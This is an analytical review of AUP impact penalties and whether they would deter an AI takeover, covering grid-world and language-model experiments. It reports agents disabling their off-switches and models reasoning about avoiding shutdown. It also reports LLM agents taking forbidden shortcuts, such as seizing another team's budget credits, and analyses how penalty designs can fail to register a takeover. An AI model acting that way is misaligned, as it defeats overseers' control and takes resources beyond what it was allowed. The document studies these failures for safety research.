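*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the simplest case, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction,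 as more money or energy might, the agent chooses that situation with probability 1.

Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices close some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which ones random agents will prefer without more information about their goals. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

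| Type of goal | Expected score if the agent rules out one outcome | Expected score if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome scores 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent wants control that protects it from the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants control that improves its chance of the best one, so neither kind of control is more powerful for both agents.

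This incompleteness is a problem for predictions, but an impact measure doesn't have to rank the two situations. Moving from the first kind of control to the second changes attainable utility by about 0.08 for the easy goal and 0.14 for the hard one. The measure counts both changes, though the size of the penalty still depends on the choice of goals.

A singleton is close to having absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Tarsney finds convergence most informative in the case of absolute power. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer another situation to having absolute power, and would strictly prefer absolute power to most other situations. If the alternative left it with very little influence, the agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to gain absolute power.

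Tarsney calls absolute power an idealisation, and arguably impossible. But a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. It would tempt most agents of this kind unless they already had very good prospects without it, or they would have to give up a lot to seek it. If many powers compete and none can hope for anything like absolute power, Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence about how agents will behave.

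The claim about ability is strongest when power is absolute. An agent that can bring about any outcome can reach the highest possible score for every goal that depends on outcomes. For each of these goals, the gain is the full difference between that score and the score if the agent does nothing. Tarsney's exception for good prospects still applies, since there is little room for improvement on a goal that the agent can already achieve almost fully.

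However, a singleton needn't have absolute power. A democratic world republic could be a singleton under Bostrom's definition even if its constitution prevented it from doing most things. Absolute power also doesn't always make its holder a singleton. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without ruling the others. The argument is therefore stronger for a machine that faces few limits after taking over than for one that has to share control or keep promises.

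### Goals that a takeover leaves unchanged

Ruling the world makes no difference to some goals, such as seeing the sun rise tomorrow, which requires no power, or building a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. A year-long takeover also doesn't help an agent achieve a goal within the next second. Ruling the world makes other goals harder to achieve, such as winning a free election or living a quiet private life, at least if the ruler can't step down. The 2018 measure counts these losses, so it can miss a takeover only when the goals it checks are unaffected.

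Adding goals that the AI's actions don't affect need not weaken the scaled penalty, because it also lowers the reference impact. In the sea-floor example, a takeover changed three goals by about 0.72 on average, and making a paperclip, the reference action, had an impact of 0.001. If the designers add 297 goals that neither action affects, the takeover's average change falls to about 0.0072 and the reference impact falls to 0.00001, so the scaled penalty is still about 72.

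The problem comes from goals that are affected by making a paperclip but not by the takeover. If making a paperclip changes the agent's ability to pursue each added goal by 0.001, the reference impact stays the same while the takeover's average change falls. With 212 such goals, the scaled penalty for the takeover falls to 1, the most the agent could earn.

A single badly chosen goal can weaken the penalty even more. Suppose the designers add one goal to the original three, that nobody ever cuts the wire on a certain workbench. Making a paperclip from this wire lowers that goal's attainable utility from 1 to 0, which raises the reference impact to about 0.25. If the takeover leaves the wire alone, its average change is about 0.54 and its scaled penalty is only about 0.21. Designers could notice that making a paperclip had a suspiciously high impact, and Turner's suggestion of using the smallest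 nonzero impact among fifty similar actions would help if one of those actions spared the wire.

Goals can also be too random. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every complete future a random score between 0 and 1, so that two nearly identical futures can have very different scores. Gallow's random desires work similarly. Say an agent that does nothing can still reach nine futures. If it makes a paperclip, it can reach nine other futures, which differ from the first nine because they all contain the paperclip. If it takes over the world, it can reach 999.

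| Action | Futures within reach | Average attainable utility | Average change compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Make a paperclip | 9 | 0.900 | 0.095 |
| Take over the world | 999 | 0.999 | 0.099 |

The paperclip gives the agent no extra power, but it replaces nine random scores with nine others. This changes the agent's prospects almost as much as the takeover does, even though the takeover gives the agent much more power. With an impact budget of 10, the scaled penalty for taking over the world is only about 0.1.

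Designers who choose auxiliary goals at random therefore need to choose from goals that give similar futures similar scores. Mapping the sea floor is such a goal, since one more paperclip barely affects it. Turner's idealised penalty also favours such goals to some extent, because it gives the most weight to short computer programs, and a short program cannot store a separate random score for every future.

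## What has been tested

No experiment has given an agent the chance to take over the world. Researchers have tested AUP in small simulated worlds, where the most an agent can do to gain power is keep itself switched on. Such tests can show whether the penalty changes an agent's behaviour, whether random auxiliary goals are good enough, and which parts of the formula matter, but they can't show how large the penalty for a real takeover would be.

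### The first grid worlds

Turner's 2018 post included results from seven grid worlds. In each, the agent is rewarded for a simple job, such as reaching a goal square, but the reward leaves out something people would care about. The agent might get a block permanently stuck in a corner, break a vase, run over a dog or stop a person from eating sushi. Turner compared an ordinary reward-maximising agent with one that planned ahead using AUP. Each auxiliary goal scored 1 for one particular arrangement of the board and 0 for all others.

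In the test world most like a takeover, an off-switch shuts the agent down before it can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch within two turns. The planning agent did not disable it, but a simpler version that learned by trial and error did.

In the dog world, the agent put off crossing the dog's path until near the end of its plan. It did this because AUP compares each step with stopping there, and stopping in the dog's path would do harm. An AUP agent may therefore avoid or postpone plans that would do harm only if interrupted.

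Turner thought the results supported the basic reasoning, but also reported a critic's view that this was like arguing that a system is highly intelligent because it can learn tic-tac-toe.

### Which parts of the formula matter

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the parts of the formula separately in five similar worlds. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it, or block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for doing its job. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

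The experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. One version of the method penalised only losses of ability, and others changed the baseline to the starting state or to a world in which the agent had never acted. The experiments also tested relative reachability, an older method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach.

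| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP learned by trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with "never acted" as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
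| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The third row is the most relevant to takeovers. An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't lose any ability to pursue other goals, so penalising only losses gives it no reason to leave the off switch alone. This is direct evidence for Turner's decision to penalise gains as well.

The table doesn't show that tracking goals works better than tracking reachable states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used AUP's baseline and counted changes in both directions. They thought AUP would have an advantage in larger worlds, because relative reachability has to consider every pair of states. In a world with 50 states, it has to consider 2,500 ordered pairs, while AUP needs only one calculation of attainable utility for each auxiliary reward.

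In the crate world, five random rewards were enough to discourage the side effect. The researchers argued that it would have taken an enormous number for one to do so by chance if an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated. This supports Turner's conjecture that the choice of goals hardly matters, though only in a world with a few dozen states.

Random scores could have made every step look impactful, but a result that Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 explains why they didn't. Suppose an agent can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, within k steps. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, its attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most:

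(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ was 0.996 in the grid worlds, so the highest possible attainable utility was 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. A step that the agent can immediately reverse changes attainable utility by at most 1. Pushing a crate into a corner can change it much more, because nothing can free the crate.

To limit how much an agent's ability can rise, the proof requires only that the agent can reach the new state, not that it can return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that the agent can certainly reach in ten steps is worth at most 9.6 more than its current state, out of a possible 100. This is close to the total of 0.095 out of 1 in the earlier example of an assured takeover ten steps away. The property that lets an AUP agent move around freely therefore also keeps the penalty small for gaining power that is already within its reach.

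### What the off-switch results mean

The version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared each action with only one step of waiting. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting barely reduces its ability to pursue other goals. This is a small example of the objection that a capable agent had the power all along.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the formula compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. Instead, it compares disabling the switch with waiting one step, so the penalty is only 1. The planning version avoids this by calculating what would happen if the agent did nothing until the ninth step, by which time it would be off.

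Looking further ahead helps here because people are about to intervene. It would not help much against an agent whose opportunity to take control will last, since the agent could wait nine steps and take control on the tenth.

The researchers also varied the penalty weight λ. The trial-and-error version disabled the switch and finished its job at weights up to 1, and left the switch alone only above 1. This is because reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent loses all the auxiliary reward it could have attained by waiting. The formula divides this loss by the same amount, which gives a penalty of 1 before weighting. Finishing the job is therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative only when λ is above 1.

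Above a weight of 1, the agent has no reason to finish its job, so it has no reason to disable the switch. The same weight would stop it from reaching the goal square even in a world without a switch. The threshold is the weight at which the agent gives up on the job, not the weight at which the formula starts to penalize disabling the switch especially heavily.

Turner ran the same check on the revised 2020 penalty, which tracks only the agent's own goal. With this penalty, the agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125. The lower threshold is an improvement because designers who followed Turner's procedure of gradually lowering the weight could lower it further before the agent became willing to disable the switch.

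However, the revised formula penalises the agent by up to about λ for each step of its best plan, and does not penalise finishing. At a weight of 0.125, eight steps would add up to a penalty of 1, equal to the whole reward, so the threshold is about what one would expect if the route had eight penalised steps. An equally long route with no switch on it should incur about the same penalty. The check therefore gives little evidence that the revised penalty distinguishes a gain in power from ordinary work. Turner called it a sanity check, and left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in more complex worlds.

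### Worlds based on the Game of Life

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* scaled AUP from environments with dozens of states to ones with billions. Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The rewards don't depend on the green patterns, which the agent can easily destroy while it works.

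The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked if the agent had never interfered. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it saw. They trained a small network to compress each view into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward, because random scores for every state would have been too hard to learn in a world this large. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain. Finally, the agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the game's reward minus the AUP penalty.

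The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

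AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered reward in only one. The researchers suspected that the penalty also happened to guide the agent's learning, which would explain why the AUP agent sometimes earned more reward than the agent without a penalty.

Other results fit less well with the idea that almost any auxiliary goals will work. When the researchers replaced the compressed view with a random combination of the pixels, AUP did little to reduce side effects in most tasks, although it cut them by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells. The researchers were also surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, the opposite of what the grid-world results had suggested. Part of the explanation may be that the networks learned some auxiliary rewards badly, so the penalty was based on poor estimates of attainable utility.

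A much simpler penalty, on the number of cells that differed from their starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and usually earned none in the world with randomly appearing cells.

A 61% cut in damage to green patterns is good for a method that has no information about which patterns matter, but the same cut in takeovers would be inadequate because an agent needs to succeed only once. The researchers also tested the agents in the same worlds where they had trained, and the penalty did nothing to prevent serious mistakes during training.

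### A penalty in the plan and a penalty in training

Turner has since added a warning to the 2018 and 2020 posts. The posts treat a reward function as if it specified an agent's goal, which Turner now calls a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. Turner writes that in many cases reward acts more like a learning rate for each piece of data, determining how strongly an experience changes the system and in which direction.

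Suppose a network controls a robot that sometimes walks round a vase and sometimes knocks it over. After each attempt, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The network may end up with a habit of steering around fragile objects without representing the penalty or aiming to keep it low.

A planner, by contrast, calculates the penalty for every plan it considers and chooses the plan with the best result, as the 2018 agents did. If a planner could take over the world, it would calculate the penalty for that plan before acting, so the arguments about the size of the penalty apply directly.

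In SafeLife, the penalty shaped the network during training, but the trained network did not calculate it when choosing actions. If such a network later had a chance to take over the world, no penalty would be applied. Its behaviour would depend on how habits it learned around green cells carried over to a new situation, even if the penalty had measured power perfectly during training.

Much of the debate concerns an agent that finds gaps in the formula because it searches for plans with a high reward and a low penalty. A trained network that doesn't aim for a high penalised reward has no reason to look for those gaps, although training could still reinforce the use of a gap that it found by chance.

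Recent evidence from a language model shows that a system's tendencies are hard to predict from its reward. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* follows the model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training that rewarded it for answers a program could check, such as in maths and coding. At 16 points in training, the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether its answers contained reasoning about topics such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself.

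The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from worked examples, and 38.2% after further training on preferred answers. During training that rewarded correct answers, it rose to 46.1% early on, then fell to 11.8% by the end. These were written answers rather than actions. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of them on average, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

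### Do language-model agents take more than they need?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten language models act when given seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, using an account with a larger computing quota, or changing the controls that would shut a machine down. Each task had eight variants, and each model ran each variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

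The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the standard variant, the rate was 4 in 210. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, the rate rose to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

In one blocked task, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

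Two variants are directly relevant to instrumental convergence. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help, which suggests that they took resources partly because the resources were useful, as the theory predicts. But they mostly did so to get past a particular obstacle, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could gain power over years.

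### Penalties on language-model agents

Few researchers have applied AUP to language-model agents. One obstacle is that the original method needs the best attainable score for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to calculate for an agent that can write any program or send any message.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace attainable utility with the opinions of other models. A main model rates each available action by how useful it is. Several weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions by their own criteria, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of:

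usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for a cautious alternative|

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 8, the cautious alternative has a usefulness of 5, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 10. The penalty is λ times that difference. If λ is 0.2, the action is worth 6 after the penalty and the system chooses it, but if λ is 0.4, the action is worth 4 and the system chooses the alternative. Turner's warning about training does not apply to this part of the design, because the system subtracts the penalty whenever it makes a choice.

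Designers choose an acceptable rate of violations, and the weight λ adjusts automatically, rising after each violation and falling after each step without one. With an acceptable rate of 10% and the step size that Overman and Bayati used, each violation adds 0.09 to λ and each step without one subtracts 0.01.

Tests of the method used text adventure games that offer players immoral ways to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty.

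| Game | Penalty | Rate of violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | none | 21.5% | 54 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 10% target | 10.9% | 49 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | none | 30.0% | 435 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 10% target | 8.2% | 332 |

In a second experiment, on repairs to real software, the rate of deliberately flawed repairs also stayed close to the targets.

These results show that a penalty shaped like AUP's can restrain a capable language model with a moderate loss of performance, but not that it would detect a gain in power. The researchers counted 13 kinds of violation, including killing, stealing and deception, but none involving power. An overseer that scores only honesty would not penalize an honest takeover. The automatic adjustment is also poorly suited to takeovers, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say the method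 is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Another test compared the adjustable version with original AUP, which uses a fixed weight, in a grid world where an agent tries to reach a goal without harming eight species. The species are common in summer and rare in winter, and the overseers' scores were real attainable utilities. In a 70-step summer run, original AUP did more harm than the adjustable version (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter, it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 squares, compared with 36. The same fixed weight can therefore be too lax in one situation and too strict in another.

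Other recent penalties target harms that designers specify in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of teams that aren't present. In situations designed as traps, a penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained with penalties for breaking rules, such as a rule against changing something without reading it first. On one benchmark, this cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty. Both results are encouraging for penalties in general, but these penalties require designers to list the harms, which AUP was meant to avoid.

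### Proposals that include AUP

Some newer designs use parts of AUP alongside other safeguards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each step with doing nothing, as AUP does, but penalises only negative effects. In the 2019 grid worlds, an AUP agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, so such a design may need a separate safeguard against gains in power.

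*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent's first priority is to wait for human approval, followed by keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured with a form of AUP) and doing its task. The weights on these goals differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing on a safety goal.

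The fourth goal uses a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything:

penalty = average over auxiliary goals of |expected score before the action − expected score after it|

Suppose the two auxiliary goals are that the off-switch works and that the power stays on. If an action lowers the agent's estimate that the switch works from 0.99 to 0.49 and leaves the other estimate unchanged, the penalty is 0.25. In Nayebi's one-round model, these estimates describe the state of the world rather than the best the agent could achieve from there. An action that made the agent much more powerful without changing any listed feature would have no penalty.

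Nayebi proves that, in the one-round model, an agent that perfectly maximises this combination of goals will defer to people, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible actions. If the agent has learned the goals imperfectly, or plans imperfectly, the probability of failure has an upper limit that grows with the size of the errors. The limit also applies to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves.

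The theorems do not test Turner's idea that a takeover must show up in the measure, because an agent's first priority restrains it if it always waits for approval, even when the impact penalty misses the takeover entirely. The proofs also assume that the agent maximises the five goals to within a known error, which Turner warns designers can't take for granted in a trained network.

Nayebi suggests estimating the impact penalty in language models from distances between their internal representations. According to Nayebi, this method works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. A takeover would probably be one of these longer tasks.

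## What this means for using impact measures

If Turner is right, any agent that makes itself a singleton incurs a large penalty, even a well-meaning one. Turner concludes that "it doesn't make much sense to speak of" a low-impact singleton. In that case, designers couldn't rely on an agent with this penalty to secure a good future for humanity on its own. It would need enough power to stop other people's dangerous AI systems before they grew too strong, and the penalty would deter it from gaining that power.

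### What a low-impact agent could still do

Turner expects these agents to be useful anyway, partly because even a badly specified goal carries some information about what people want. An agent rewarded for making paperclips will prefer plans that make some. People can also switch it off if they dislike what it starts to do, since it hasn't gained power over them. Turner imagines an agent that makes paperclip production a little more efficient, without copying itself or building lots of factories.

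One reader expected such an agent to make very few paperclips. Turner replied that the agent weighs the penalty against its goal, and that the penalty doesn't forbid every small gain in power. But Turner agreed that these agents would not be competitive at many tasks. They might be competitive at narrower ones, such as putting apples on plates, doing construction work and perhaps answering questions.

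Answering questions may be the most valuable of these, because the answers could help people solve problems that the agent can't solve by acting. In 2018, Turner hoped that low-impact agents could serve as technical advisers to AI safety researchers. Turner also recognised that using their advice might not be low-impact. Shah gave the example of asking an agent to design a robot that cares for old people. The design might teach people enough to build a dangerous AI. Shah tentatively claimed that AUP would either fail at this task or allow some version of it that ends in catastrophe.

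Impact measures are also a bad fit for some jobs that don't need large effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), point out that doing nothing is not always safe. An AI driving on a highway, for example, will probably crash if it does nothing. Suppose its attainable utilities average 0.9 while the car stays on the road and 0.1 after a crash. Steering then changes the average by 0.8 compared with doing nothing. With the earlier reference impact of 0.001 and impact budget of 10, the scaled penalty for steering is 80, so the agent lets the car crash.

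Designers could replace inaction with a default policy that experts know to be safe, such as having a self-driving car slow down and pull over. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible. An AI that already runs a power grid would present the same difficulty. The method therefore suits agents that start with little responsibility better than agents that people already depend on.

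### Setting the price of a takeover

Even if the measure registers every takeover, an agent may still attempt one, because the penalty lowers a plan's score without ruling the plan out. If designers count impact in paperclips, the agent scores each plan by its value to the primary goal minus its impact divided by the budget N. A takeover is worth attempting if its value exceeds this penalty and no other plan scores higher.

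One reader wanted a hard limit on impact instead, and imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1, so no plan can be valuable enough to justify an impact greater than N. A badly specified goal can still cause trouble below that level. If the goal gives a harmful plan a score of 1 when people would give it 0, the agent will accept any penalty below 1 to carry out that plan.

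Turner's method for choosing N is to start with a very small budget, raise it slowly, and stop once the agent does something useful enough. The invented example below shows how this works for an agent that makes paperclips.

| Plan | Value to the agent's goal | Impact, in paperclips | Budget above which the agent prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Repair an old machine | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |
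| Build a second machine | 0.7 | 100 | 267 |
| Take over the world's steel supply | 1.0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The agent switches to a more valuable plan when the budget exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra value. Building a second machine adds 80 to the impact of a repair and 0.3 to its value, so the agent prefers building once the budget passes about 267. The takeover adds another 900 to the impact and another 0.3 to the value, so the agent doesn't prefer it until the budget passes 3,000. Designers who raise the budget slowly will see the agent repair a machine and then build one long before it would take over anything. A hard limit would give them less warning, since the agent would choose the takeover as soon as the limit reached 1,000.

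Designers won't have a table like this for a real agent. Turner proved in 2020 that four numbers are enough: the highest impact of any reasonable plan, the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan, and the lowest and highest values of the reasonable plans. Suppose reasonable plans have impacts of at most 100 and values from 0.4 to 0.7, while every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 1,000.

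At a budget of 333, the best reasonable plan is worth at least 0.7 − 100/333, or about 0.4, after its penalty. It therefore beats every plan with a value below 0.4, so the agent already does something useful. At any budget below 1,000, a catastrophic plan is worth less than doing nothing. The designers can therefore safely choose a budget between 333 and 1,000.

The safe range is wider than this, because the agent won't choose a catastrophic plan unless it also prefers that plan to the reasonable ones. A catastrophic plan has at least 900 more impact than a reasonable one and at most 0.6 more value, so the agent can't prefer it until the budget passes 1,500. That makes the top of the safe range 4.5 times the bottom. Designers can't skip over such a range if they double the budget each time, but they might if they multiply it by ten.

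Designers can start near the bottom of this range if they can estimate the four numbers. If they know only that the top is several times the bottom, they don't know where the range lies, and with a large unit even a first setting of "1" could be too high. Turner's solution in that case is to start with the impact of making one paperclip and raise the budget by that amount each time. This is slow. In the example, the agent would do nothing for the first 50 settings and wouldn't build a second machine until more than 200 settings after that.

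### Whether a small increase is safe

The reader who prompted Turner's remark about singletons had objected to this procedure in 2018. Turner had said that designers who start with a small budget shouldn't expect a shock when they increase it slightly. The reader saw no reason to believe this, because an agent might do nothing at one setting and something terrible at the next.

Suppose the takeover in the example had an impact of only 110, slightly more than building a second machine. The agent would still start repairing the old machine at a budget of 50. It would prefer the repair up to a budget of at least 149, but at 151 it would take over the steel supply. It would never build the second machine, so the designers would see no intermediate behaviour to warn them.

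Turner replied that the first plan to make some progress on a goal is unlikely to also raise the agent's chance of survival from its normal level to nearly 1. There seemed to be a qualitative jump between modest work that people approve of and a plan that resists their control.

This reply is strongest when people are watching closely. A trusted agent already expects to stay on, so its jump in penalty has to come from something else, such as the resources it gains.

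The 2020 theorem is a better answer because it doesn't assume that behaviour changes smoothly. It requires only a large gap in impact between reasonable and catastrophic plans. But it doesn't show that the gap exists, and under Turner's revised penalty, an agent's best plan incurred the same penalty whether the plan was to build a factory or take over the world. Turner acknowledged that designers would still have to judge the gap informally, but thought they would at least be reasoning about the right thing.

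In an unpredictable world, an impact measure can also penalise ordinary actions nearly as much as real harm. Lindner and colleagues consider environments in which small actions have large effects, as when a robot's movements eventually change the weather. If the measure penalises those effects, the agent either does nothing or, once designers lower the weight on the penalty, acts with too little restraint. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences well, because it foresees more of them. Designers could limit its foresight, but it would then be worse at avoiding harm.

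Turner answers that AUP measures abilities instead of physical changes. Rearranging unreachable stars would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't affect what the agent can do, and changing the weather on another continent may not affect it much either. Measuring abilities helps only if the auxiliary goals are insensitive to such physical details. Krakovna worried that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner disagreed, and described goals that add up scores for the colours an agent sees. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, an agent scored on seeing blue can look elsewhere, so its ability to see blue barely changes.

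### Shah's three-way conflict

Turner wanted a measure that designers could specify without describing human values. Shah doubts that any measure can meet this condition, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. Meeting only the first two conditions is easy. For example, if an agent's goal has a maximum score of 1, a penalty of 2 on every action except doing nothing would outweigh any possible gain. The agent would therefore do nothing, so it would never cause a catastrophe but would do no useful work either.

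Shah illustrates the conflict with AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go. If people had cared above everything else about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that ignores values has to treat AlphaGo the same way whatever people care about, so it must either forbid the program even when it is harmless or allow it even when it is catastrophic.

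Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off. People can recover from a lost game, but a real catastrophe destroys their ability to achieve many different goals. Another reader suggested that a single event can completely ruin some human goals, such as never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner agreed that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, but considered that a separate problem and doubted that people's goals are so absolute.

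Turner's reply is plausible, but it assumes that people can recover from most single setbacks. That is a claim about human values, so the argument that the formula is safe depends on human values even if the formula itself contains none.

Turner also thought it far too early to call such a measure impossible after only two months of work on AUP. If a catastrophe could have a low impact, critics should be able to describe one, and Turner had yet to see an example. Shah had no proof but thought that anyone proposing a measure should explain how it avoids the conflict. Turner later suggested, with low confidence, a similar limit. A measure might have only two of three advantages: allowing large effects, needing no ready-made description of the world, and assuming little about human values. Turner placed AUP among the methods that give up large effects.

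In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the bucket holds some special kind of water, and the robot can't tell whether it matters without knowing something about what people want.

Krakovna thought impact measures could still be useful despite this. Designers could add information about human preferences by choosing which features of the world the measure tracks, or by giving more weight to the options people care about. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values directly. A possible advantage is that the low-impact part of the reward would be separate, so people could inspect it to see what the AI had learned to leave alone.

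Some of this information may be easy to get. Krakovna has pointed to a method by Shah and colleagues that infers what people care about from the state of the world when the AI starts work. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests they have been walking around it.

A commenter on the same debate was less hopeful, arguing that splitting a hard problem in two helps only if each part can be solved without the other. A measure that depends on human values can't be finished until researchers know how to specify those values.

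The conflict is milder for takeovers alone than Shah's general claim suggests. A measure doesn't need human values to detect that an agent can now do almost anything, but it would need them to distinguish a welcome singleton from an unwelcome one, or to let an agent deflect an asteroid while stopping it from seizing a government. Designers who leave values out can still try to block every takeover, but they lose the large benefits that only a powerful agent could provide.

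### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the most likely disaster would involve a takeover. He expected people to use AI to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems. The world would change faster and become harder to understand, so people would depend on AI more. They might want to slow down but feel unable to, because they wouldn't trust everyone else to wait. He thought the world would probably "drift off the rails" over months or years.

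Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have a higher impact than the intended ones. An AI that helps a ministry write good regulations may change the world as much as one that helps it write subtly bad ones. Low impact would be the right aim if everyone could build a system that transforms the world but had agreed not to, and the main danger was building one by accident. Christiano thought this was unlikely.

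Turner replied that impact measures could slow the drift. Each agent could change the world only slightly in any direction, and no single agent would surprise people with a sudden gain in capability. With a good measure, the combined impact of many agents would not exceed the sum of their impact budgets.

That sum could still be large. In the sea-floor example, the takeover had an impact of about 720 paperclips, and the agent had an impact budget of 10 paperclips. Together, 72 such agents could have as much impact as the takeover, and a large company might run thousands.

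AUP might not detect the loss of control, since it measures what each agent can do. Suppose ten thousand firms each let an AI choose their suppliers, and each AI's average attainable utility rises by 0.0001. That is a tenth of the impact of one paperclip, so the scaled penalty is 0.01. Each AI would accept the job if doing it were worth more than 0.01 to its goal. People would then control none of the firms' purchasing, even though no single AI had gained much power.

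Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that losses of this kind could add up to an existential catastrophe. Incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the main systems of society, even if no single advance transformed the world and no AI was openly hostile. Today's trends and incentives might be enough to cause this.

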